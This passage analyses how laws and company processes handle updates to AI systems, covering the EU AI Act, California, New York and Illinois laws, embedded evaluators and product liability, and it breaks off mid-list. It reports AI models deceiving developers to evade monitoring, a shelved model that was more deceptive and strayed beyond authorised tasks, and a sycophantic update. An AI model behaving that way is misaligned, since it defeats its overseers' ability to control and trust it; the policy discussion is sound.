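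Inspectors have particular trouble with hazards that only the company knows about. These hazards are the main reason for letting companies write their own plans, but they are also the easiest to leave out, and a company may be tempted to do so if they are expensive to fix. An AI developer that discovers a new form of deception in its own tests could be tempted in the same way.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

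The failure of delegated oversight at Boeing, which began with a software change, shows how a company can hide a hazard. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they do these checks.

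Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the system to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training officials about this change. The airlines' manuals did not mention MCAS. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on the aircraft triggered MCAS, leading to two crashes that killed 346 people.

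*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of a US House transportation committee investigation, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not report it to the agency. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure.

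The FAA also had detailed technical standards, so this wasn't purely process-based regulation. Still, the crashes exposed a weakness that any process-based system can have. Boeing had procedures, qualified staff and extensive documentation, but the people who knew about the hazard worked for the company that would have to pay for a delay, and the officials who could have insisted on more training based their decision on an earlier version of the software.

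### When does a plan change what a company does?

The food plant and Boeing cases suggest that process rules work best when someone outside the company can judge the plan itself. USDA inspectors could check a temperature log, but many could not tell whether the company had chosen the right temperature. An AI regulator would have the same problem if its staff could confirm that a developer had run its tests but could not identify which tests were missing. The small size of the EU's unit for the most capable models, 36 people, is therefore worrying, even if its members are very good.

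It also helps if the regulator has evidence that the company did not produce. The USDA had meat samples. An AI regulator could use random checks of a system's outputs, reports from deployers, or tests by outsiders. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that regulators usually combine management requirements with specific rules for particular sources of risk. They also say regulators need audits and field inspections to enforce them.

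A change to the system should trigger a new review of the developer's plan. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training for the Boeing 737 MAX did not know that MCAS, part of its flight-control software, had become more powerful, so they based their decision on an earlier version. A developer's risk assessment can become outdated in the same way when someone adds a tool to the model or trains it further.

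Finally, the people who find a problem need some protection from those who want to release the product. Whistleblower laws and independent evaluators can provide part of this protection. A company can provide more by setting the pass mark before it sees the results, because a failing score is harder to dismiss than a colleague's impression that a model is slightly off.

It will be very hard to show statistically that such measures prevent disasters. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) explains that catastrophic failures are too rare and complex for researchers to demonstrate the effect easily. Suppose an industry has one disaster every ten years on average and a new process halves the rate. The chance of a decade without a disaster rises from 37% to 61%, so such a decade would be only weak evidence that the process worked. Regulators of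 frontier AI (the most capable models) will have to judge such measures by near misses and by whether companies act on their own test results.

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose drafting was led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), describes one way to do this. The European Commission notes that the chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers. The Code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign it still have to comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code may shape what people expect of frontier developers worldwide.

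A provider that signs writes a general framework for managing risks, and a model report that explains why it considers the risks of a particular model acceptable. An update creates a new duty if it materially undermines that explanation. Further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer could do this. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

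This is a better trigger than the size of the change, because a small adjustment could remove a safeguard that the whole argument depended on, while a large one might leave the argument intact. The trigger also applies when a model stays the same but its use changes, or when a model is involved in a serious incident. But the provider is the first to judge whether its own explanation still holds, and the Code sets no numerical threshold for "materially".

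The Code reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has normally been through the full process. Whether a model qualifies depends partly on whether the two perform comparably on benchmarks, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article. If it qualifies, the provider can skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires. A provider can also skip this evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers also need not publish summaries of their frameworks and reports for similarly safe models.

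The exemption is sensible in principle, because a provider that releases a smaller version of a tested model shouldn't have to start again. But a model's behaviour can change even when its benchmark results stay similar, as happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The Code also tells providers to consider other known differences that could increase the risk, but this doesn't cover differences they haven't noticed.

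The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which the AI Act does not do for these models. Providers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and fifteen for most other serious harm. They must also keep detailed safety records for at least ten years and protect whistleblowers, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains. After an accident, investigators could use the records to find out what the provider knew when it released each version.

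### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model of this kind, or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

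Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own definition of a substantial modification. The definition could be demanding, such as any change that shifts the results of a dangerous-capability test by more than two percentage points, or so vague that almost no update would qualify. Because the definition is published, critics can challenge it, and if it is clear, the state's attorney general can check whether the company followed it. But the law gives the attorney general little basis for objecting to a weak definition that the company follows.

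In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, California requires both planning and implementation. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. If they make a material change to a framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. California's law is stronger than the Massachusetts pollution law, which lets companies ignore their plans, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

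SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition depends on harm that has already happened, but one part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That part would therefore cover some near misses that the EU's definition can leave out, although developers and regulators could easily disagree about what counts as "materially" higher.

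New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The incident triggers the reporting duty, so a developer would have to report a critical incident even if it had decided that the update that caused it was too small to mention.

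Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit can't check every update before release. If a developer updates a model every few months, an auditor may examine some versions only after users have moved on to newer ones. But an auditor could look for patterns that aren't visible in any single report, such as a company repeatedly deciding that its updates fall just below the threshold for a new assessment.

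The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors check. Auditors who only confirm that a developer followed its own framework will be in the same position as the USDA inspectors who could not judge a plant's plan. Auditors also have a conflict of interest when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Coglianese and Lazer point out that this arrangement gives the regulator two organisations to watch, because it has to ask whether the company complied and, if it did not, whether the auditor should have noticed.

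### Should the law regulate the model or the company?

The computing power used for a model determines whether SB 53 applies, and the developer's revenue determines how much the developer has to do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) argues that laws should focus on the company instead of the model. For example, a law could apply to developers that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year.

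Part of their case is that the computing power used to train a model is an unreliable guide to how dangerous it is. Developers can improve a model by giving it more computing time to answer, and better methods can produce the same abilities with less training. A training-compute threshold that identifies the most dangerous models one year may miss them the next. Spending on research is also a rough measure, but it should identify the companies at the frontier even when their methods change.

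They also argue that many risks come from what a company does and not from any one model it sells. A developer might use an unreleased model to write its own code, fail to protect its weights from thieves, or ignore a warning from its staff. Rules that take effect when a product is released could miss all of this. If a company replaces its models every few weeks, a duty on the company continues without anyone having to decide whether the latest version counts as a new model.

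However, company-level rules would miss some dangerous developers. A small company could cheaply remove the safeguards from a large model that anyone can download, and never reach the spending threshold. A large company might try to stay under the threshold by dividing its work among subsidiaries, but the law can count them together, as SB 53 does for revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that other triggers may be needed alongside a company-level one.

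A more basic objection is that a well-run company can still release a bad update. The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot did not settle whether a company's general quality predicts the safety of its next product, and OpenAI's release process did not stop the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Company-level rules can make such failures less likely, but each update still needs testing.

*Regulating AI Agents* has arguments for and against regulating the developer's process. It criticises rules built around separate models and systems, because many risks arise only when someone uses an AI agent in a real setting. It also warns that the AI Act gives providers a lot of discretion and industry a large role in setting standards, which could weaken the constraints. Rules that let each company design its own process would probably make this second problem worse. A company-level trigger may therefore work best for deciding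 who must have a process and open it to inspection, while more specific rules decide which updates need which tests.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have begun to let outsiders watch their processes from the inside. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced in October that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

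OpenAI made a similar announcement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These evaluators are better placed than the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, because they work for other organisations and can tell the public what they find. They could also see things that a test of a finished model would not reveal, such as an argument about whether to postpone a release, or a test that the company stopped running after poor results.

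The evaluators are less independent than bank examiners, who have legal powers and don't have to leave when a bank dislikes their conclusions. The evaluators' access depends on agreements that the companies chose to make. An evaluator that wanted to keep its access might soften a criticism without being asked, though there is no public evidence that this has happened.

Limits on publication matter for a similar reason. A company has good grounds to remove details that would help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but readers can't tell whether it removed something dangerous or something embarrassing. Evaluators could partly solve this by stating how much the company removed, what kind of information it was, and whether they agreed with the removal. A delay can also make a report much less useful, because the company may have replaced the version it covers by the time it is published.

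Even with an agreed scope, the evaluators may also examine the wrong part of a company's process. If they examine how OpenAI tests for cyberattacks, they may learn nothing about how it decides that an update to a chatbot's personality is ready. Access to release decisions would be especially valuable for systems that change often, because the evaluators could compare the updates a company studied closely with those it treated as routine.

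### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest recent case of a developer's process stopping a release is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

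Shelving the model fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to let problems such as deception block a launch. The decision presumably put the company at a disadvantage, since its competitors were releasing models too. It is better evidence than another written commitment would have been.

This is still only one decision, and outsiders can't tell how close it was. The model may have failed so badly that any company would have stopped it, or OpenAI may have applied a strict standard to a borderline case. Commercial reasons could also have made the decision easier, particularly if a better model was nearly ready (OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November). There is also no public evidence that the decision depended on a law, so the case shows more about OpenAI's own process than about process-based regulation.

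A model that the process stopped is also weak evidence about the models it let through. If a developer's tests catch six out of ten bad updates, the developer can soon point to a model it shelved, even though the other four updates reach the public. To estimate how good the tests are, an evaluator would need to know how many updates the developer considered, how many it stopped and why, and how many of the released updates it later had to withdraw or repair. Developers already have most of these figures, and an auditor or an embedded evaluator could publish them without revealing how any model works.

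## Who must do what when many companies shape one system?

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, one company had both the test results and the power to stop the release. A hospital's summarising tool is different. The model developer knows how the model performed in tests, the software company writes the prompts, and the hospital decides how far doctors rely on the summaries. The law has to settle which of them must test, warn and repair. It can do this in three ways:

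- *One answerable party.* A single company answers for the whole system, whoever built the parts. Britain does this for self-driving cars.
- *Fixed roles.* The law lists duties for each type of company, such as developers and deployers.
- *Moving duties.* Whoever makes a decisive change takes over responsibility for the result.

| Approach | Assumption about knowledge | Assumption about control | How it can fail |
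|---|---|---|---|
| One answerable party | It can find out what its suppliers did | It can make them fix their parts | A small company depends on a large supplier that won't answer its questions |
| Fixed roles | Each role comes with the knowledge its duties require | Companies stay in their roles | A customer retrains the system and so does a developer's work |
| Moving duties | Companies notice when a change is decisive | Whoever makes the change can assess the whole system | A customer changes the system's purpose without realising that this matters |

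### How the AI Act combines them

Engler and Renda, writing for the Centre for European Policy Studies, criticised the original proposal for the AI Act because it assumed a simple chain in which one company puts a system on the market and is responsible for it. They described seven arrangements that occur in practice. The final Act is more flexible. The provider of a high-risk system is still responsible for the whole system, but model providers and deployers have their own fixed duties, and Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to another company in some cases.

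A product built on another company's model therefore contains two regulated things. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for AI agents, one set of rules covers the general-purpose model and its provider, and another covers the system and its provider. The same applies to the summarising tool. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the model provider must document the model's capabilities and limitations, keep that documentation up to date, and give it to companies that build on the model. Some open-source models are exempt.

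Supervision can be divided too. Under the July 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council, the EU's AI Office alone supervises most systems built by the same company or corporate group as their model. If another company builds the system, a national authority normally supervises it, while the Commission supervises the model. If an update to the model then makes the summarising tool worse, the national authority and the Commission may each have only part of the evidence.

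### Article 25, step by step

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the amended text, which will apply along with the other high-risk rules from December 2027. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of three things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on sale. For example, a recruitment agency sells a vendor's hiring tool under the agency's brand. The two companies can agree in their contract to divide the obligations differently.
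- It makes a substantial modification (broadly, an unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose), and the system remains high-risk. A retailer might add video analysis to its hiring tool.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. A company might turn a general chatbot into a tool that ranks CVs.

The duties then move as follows:

1. The company that made the change takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment.
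2. The original provider is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system". It presumably remains the provider of the copies that nobody has changed.
3. The original provider must still cooperate. Where relevant, it has to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing.
4. The original provider escapes the duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one.

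The amendments added the details in step 3, and the description of failure modes may be the most useful. If a vendor knows that its tool misreads career gaps, the retailer should learn this before using the tool for promotions, because its own tests might not reveal the problem. The original provider can still protect its trade secrets, so the companies may argue about how much detail it must disclose.

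The exclusion in step 4 makes sense because a company that sells a writing assistant shouldn't have to help every customer who wants to turn it into a medical device. But it may also let the maker of a general-purpose chatbot avoid this duty by adding a sentence to its terms of use. Schnurr asks where such a restriction has to appear and whether the provider must support it with technical safeguards. Regulators should also look at the company's marketing, because a provider that advertises its chatbot to recruiters has not clearly excluded recruitment, even if its terms prohibit that use.

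A customer can still become a provider despite the exclusion. If a company ignores it and ranks CVs with the chatbot, the company takes on all the provider's duties and loses its right to the original provider's help. That may be fair to the company, but applicants are then ranked by a less well-tested system.

### A provider that doesn't know it is one

Schnurr points out that the AI Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The new provider has to register a high-risk system in an EU database, but the original provider would have to search for the entry. A company that sells thousands of customers access to its system also can't easily monitor what they all build.

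A careful customer will probably contact the vendor anyway, because it needs the documentation. The difficult case is a customer that doesn't know it has become a provider. Suppose a retailer's HR department starts using its hiring tool for promotions without asking a lawyer. The retailer has then replaced the vendor as the provider of that copy. If neither realises this, nobody carries out the new assessment or monitors the tool in its new use. The vendor may also keep sending updates that it has tested only for ranking job applicants.

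Requiring customers to notify the original provider would help, but only when they know that they have made a decisive change. Legislators could also keep the original provider's duties in force until it learns of the change. This would be hard on a provider that could not find out, so the extension should perhaps apply only if the provider could easily have detected the change. For example, a provider that runs a hiring tool on its own servers can easily record that a customer has connected a new source of data.

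### The one-third rule for modified models

Article 25 covers AI systems. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set a one-third threshold. The Commission assumes that a modification changes the model enough to make the modifier its provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

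Suppose a model has 400 billion weights and its developer trained it on 12.5 trillion tokens. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token, which gives:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.25 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations

The line is a third of this, or 10²⁵ operations. A company that continues to train all the weights would cross it after about 4.2 trillion tokens:

| Modification | Operations | Over the line? |
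|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | No, by a factor of about 400,000 |
| Further training on 1 trillion tokens of medical text | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens of Scandinavian text | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Suppose the 10,000 examples in the first row teach the model to answer dangerous requests that it used to refuse. This could make the model far more dangerous than any amount of Scandinavian text would, but the company would still be far below the threshold. The rule measures how much training a company did, which is a poor guide to what the model learned.

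The Commission reasonably wants to avoid imposing a model provider's duties on every company that adapts a model, and computing power is easier to measure than danger. Even a company that crosses the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission accepts that each case needs its own assessment. It could therefore argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk, even if the training used little computing power. But the same FAQ describes crossing the threshold as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider, so a company below it could fairly claim to have followed the Commission's advice.

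A better rule would add a test of behaviour. For example, a modifier could become a provider if the model's refusal rate on a fixed set of dangerous requests fell from 98% to below 90%, however little training this took. Abraham and Bucknall's proposed capability trigger works similarly. Companies would need access to the test without being able to train their models to pass it. The rule would also do little about people who publish altered models anonymously.

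The compute rule is also hard to apply when a modifier doesn't know how much computing power the original developer used. According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier that can't estimate this figure for a model with systemic risk should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations to modify the example model would be over this substitute threshold but well under the real one. An original developer that keeps its figure secret can therefore increase its customers' duties.

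Modifications can also add up. Suppose three companies in turn each train the model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations. If each counts only its own training, none crosses the threshold, although together they have used 90% as much computing power as the original developer.

The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change the one-third rule, and the Commission appears not to have revised it by early December. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by another law firm, Orrick, notes that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible for a modified model and suggests that providers and their licensees address this in their contracts.

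### How contracts move responsibility

The AI Act also relies on contracts when nobody has modified the system. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and each third party that supplies a part of it must have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The duty covers suppliers of AI systems, models, tools, services, components and processes. Suppliers that release tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are releasing general-purpose models.

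The Act doesn't list what the agreement should contain. For the summarising tool, the software company would want at least advance notice of each new model version, enough time with the old version to test the new one, and a description of known faults. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which would especially help companies too small to negotiate their own.

A written agreement is difficult when the companies have never dealt with each other. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, gives the example of a company that accesses a model through a cloud service. It has a contract with the cloud service, but perhaps none with the model's developer or the supplier of the fine-tuning data. A company whose intermediate product uses another company's model, as Microsoft's Copilot uses OpenAI's, may not know everything about that model either.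 The operator of a search engine that an AI system queries while running may not even know that the search engine has become part of a high-risk system.

Information about updates then has to pass through the hosting service, which may not pass it on. CERRE (2025) warns that the AI Act barely considers these services, although they could be pivotal for sharing information and monitoring risk. Abraham and Bucknall checked seven of them against four transparency criteria, and six met three of the criteria. The main gaps concerned changes the host makes when running a model, such as lowering numerical precision, and changes made by the model's developer. The software company would need to know about both kinds of change to decide whether to test its tool again.

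In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) help explain why responsibility often ends up with the weaker party. Each company can usually see only a short way along the chain, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". A few large providers also serve many small customers, who have little power to change the terms. The provider can keep control of its service while its contract makes the customer responsible for how it performs.

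Suppose the model developer's terms let it change the model at any time, and the developer promises nothing about accuracy and tells customers to check the outputs. The software company can't check every summary, so its own terms require the hospital to have a doctor do so. The hospital puts the same instruction in its staff handbook. Responsibility for an allergy missing from a summary now falls on a doctor on a night shift, who can't change the model and may not know that someone else has changed it.

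Moving responsibility towards the user can be reasonable. The hospital knows its patients, and only the doctor can compare a summary with the patient it describes. It becomes a problem when a company passes on a duty without the information or control needed to carry it out. Some contracts even take away that information or control. For example, if a model provider's terms restrict benchmarking, a customer may be responsible for the model's accuracy but hesitate to measure it.

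The July 2026 amendments give smaller companies some help. Breaching the duty to cooperate or the duty to make a written agreement can now lead to the same fines as breaching other high-risk rules, so a large supplier has a stronger reason to answer its customers' questions. But Article 25(4) makes both sides responsible for the written agreement. If a model developer refuses to sign an adequate one, the small software company is also in breach, and the Act doesn't explain how an authority should treat the two companies. It would make sense to fine only the company that refused.

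Schnurr warns that suppliers may also withhold their products from high-risk customers if the duty to share information seems uncertain or excessive, which would be particularly harmful in fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. Clear model terms would reduce this risk more than a vague duty backed by a large fine.

### Colorado's developers and deployers

Colorado's AI law, SB 24-205, relied mainly on fixed roles. It addressed discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. The table describes the version the governor signed in May 2024. The legislature later postponed its start to 30 June 2026 amid disputes over rewriting it, so the 2024 text is useful here as an example of design but not as a guide to current law.

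| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in the system's intended and contracted uses | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in its own use |
| Information | Give deployers documentation on the system's data, limits and testing | Tell people when the system helps to make an important decision about them |
| After a substantial modification | Update a public statement about its systems within 90 days | Complete a new impact assessment within 90 days |
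| On discovering discrimination | Tell the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days | Tell the attorney general within 90 days |

Under the Colorado text, a company that intentionally and substantially modified a system also counted as a developer. The text had no counterpart to the EU rule that releases the original provider, so both companies could have duties at once. This would avoid cases where the vendor is no longer responsible and the retailer doesn't know that it now is. But two companies with the same duty may each expect the other to carry it out.

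Colorado's law was weaker in other ways. Deployers had up to 90 days to assess a modified system and could use it in the meantime, whereas the EU requires a new assessment first. Deployers also didn't have to tell the developer about discrimination they discovered, although the developer is often the only company that can fix it for everyone. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers to inform the provider of serious incidents. And because the developer's duty of care covered only "contracted" uses, a developer could reduce that duty by contracting for fewer uses.

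### Four systems in one hospital

In Schnurr's hospital example, one vendor's planned recalibration of its risk tool could make another vendor's alarm system worse, even if every company followed the rules. The alarm system monitors patients on the ward after surgery. It alerts nurses sooner about patients the risk tool rates as high-risk, and later about low-risk patients to limit false alarms. The hospital's other two systems are linked to these. An anaesthesia adviser gives more cautious advice for high-risk patients, and a bed manager helps decide who needs intensive care and who can go home, partly based on the alarm system's estimates.

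Suppose the old risk tool exaggerated the danger for elderly patients. It gave an 81-year-old woman a 12% risk of complications, above the 10% cut-off for "high-risk". The new version gives her 8%, which is closer to the truth. Because she is no longer classed as high-risk, the alarm system now warns the nurses when her heart rate passes 125 instead of 110. Her heart rate reaches 118 and no alarm sounds. The old tool's mistake had acted as a safety margin, and the alarm system's vendor had tested its product with that margin in place.

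Someone could have foreseen this only by putting together three facts:

| | Did it know that the scores would shift? | Did it know that the alarm system used them? | Did it know how the alarms would respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tool's vendor | Yes | Perhaps not | No |
| Alarm system's vendor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital | Only if the vendor explained it | Yes | Probably not in detail |

The rule on substantial modification would not have applied, because the risk tool's vendor had planned the change. The duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) would not have applied either, since nobody had become a new provider. The written agreement under Article 25(4) could have brought the problem to light before anyone was hurt, if it had required the risk tool's vendor to announce changes in the tool's scores. But it is unclear whether that vendor "supplies" a part of the alarm system when the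 hospital bought the two products separately and connected them, and the two vendors may never have spoken.

The duty in Article 72 to monitor interactions with other AI systems fits best. The risk tool's scores are inputs to the alarm system, so the alarm system's vendor could do this cheaply by monitoring them. Suppose 30% of patients normally arrive with a high-risk rating, and the hospital operates on 200 people a week. In the week after the update, only 44 have that rating instead of the expected 60. Chance alone would produce a fall this large less than once in a hundred weeks, so the vendor would have good reason to ask what had changed.

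Even so, some patients would spend a week or more with the wrong alarm settings. To prevent that, the hospital would have to keep a list of which systems feed which others, and the risk tool's vendor would have to explain before each update how its scores will shift. The alarm system's vendor would then have to test its product with the new scores before the hospital installs them. The AI Act doesn't clearly require all of this, but the hospital could write it into its purchasing contracts now. It buys from all four vendors, so it has much more bargaining power than a small software company that rents a model from a large AI developer.

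## Who pays when a changed system causes harm?

When an authority fines a company for breaking the AI Act, the people injured by the company's system don't receive the money. To get compensation, they usually have to sue or threaten to sue, and the two main grounds are negligence and strict product liability.

In a negligence claim, the injured person has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict product liability, they have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, whether or not anyone was careless. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* lists three kinds of defect in US law: a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design and a failure to warn. For example, a kettle could have a loose wire, a shape that tips over easily, or a handle that gets hot without a warning on the box.

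Suppose a phone app uses another company's language model to give advice about symptoms. In March 2028 the app's maker installs a new version of the model. A user with a painful calf and shortness of breath asks the app what to do, and it recommends two days of rest. The user has a blood clot, which reaches the lungs and does permanent damage. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI over similar events, alleging that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice delayed treatment until the pastor had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

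The app's user would struggle to prove who was at fault. The app maker can blame the model, and the model provider can blame the app's system prompt. The user's phone probably doesn't show which model version gave the advice, and the app maker may have replaced that version before a lawyer asks about it. Asking the same question again may produce a different answer.

Even perfect records might not settle whether the update caused the error. Suppose the old version wrongly reassured 2 in 100 people with these symptoms and the new one wrongly reassures 5. If the old version would have failed two of those five people anyway, there is a 60% chance that the update caused the error for this user. That is enough for a court that requires causation to be more likely than not, but not for one that requires a high degree of probability.

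### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is meant to make such claims easier. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive applies to products that go on the market on or after 9 December 2026. The published text had left out 9 December itself, but a correction added it, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains.

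Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by the same day, and many will be late. Reed Smith, a law firm, found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, while Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). The directive binds governments, so an injured person in a country that misses the deadline generally can't rely on it directly against a company.

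Article 4(1) counts software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and the preamble treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in the software.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning affects the product. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. Scherer had worried that the designer might instead be excused because the product learned after release.

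However, under Article 7(3), a court cannot find a product defective just because a better one exists, including an earlier or later version. The health app's user could cite the old version's results as evidence, but would also have to show that the new version was less safe than people could expect.

### Updates and modified products

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market (Article 11(1)(c)). This is fair to a kettle maker whose customer damages the wiring. But Article 11(2) removes this defence when the defect is due to software, updates, missing safety updates or substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has that control if it authorises someone else's update or can send updates. The health app's maker therefore can't escape liability by showing that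 the app was safe when it launched.

Another company can become liable by changing the product. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. If a clinic retrained its own copy of the app for children and offered it to patients, it could be liable for bad advice to a child. It would not be liable if it proved that the defect was in a part it hadn't changed (Article 11(1)(g)). To avoid liability, the original maker could try to show that the defect arose after its control had ended.

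The directive uses product-safety law's definition of a substantial modification where there is one. For a high-risk AI system, this would presumably be the AI Act's definition, which excludes planned changes. A planned update can therefore make the manufacturer liable without creating a new product.

Whether a change is a substantial modification or a routine update affects how long people have to claim. They have three years to sue after they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue (Article 16). But Article 17 ends most claims ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten- or 25-year period, unlike a routine update. If the app first went on sale in January 2027 and a routine update injured someone in 2038, the right to claim could have expired before the injury.

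Products on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the old law (Article 21). The preamble treats a substantially modified product as new from the moment of the change, even if the change comes from an update or continuous learning. This suggests a chatbot launched in 2023 could come under the new rules after a large enough update, but companies and claimants are likely to argue over which updates qualify.

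### Getting the evidence

The user still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them (Article 10(1)). Articles 9 and 10 make this easier in several ways:

- *Disclosure.* Once the user has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. This could include a list of model versions and test results in a form that a non-specialist can understand. The court has to protect trade secrets.
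- *Presumed defect.* The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
- *Presumed cause.* If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- *Excessive difficulty.* If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the user has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

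The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. Disclosure also helps little if the company never logged its model versions. The preamble treats missing logs as a reason to presume a defect only where another law required the product to keep them. Article 9 covers evidence held by the defendant, and the preamble leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The app maker may never have seen the model provider's tests, so the user would do better to sue both.

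The rules may also vary between countries. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could help claimants but may conflict with the directive.

### The health app claim

The user could sue several parties:

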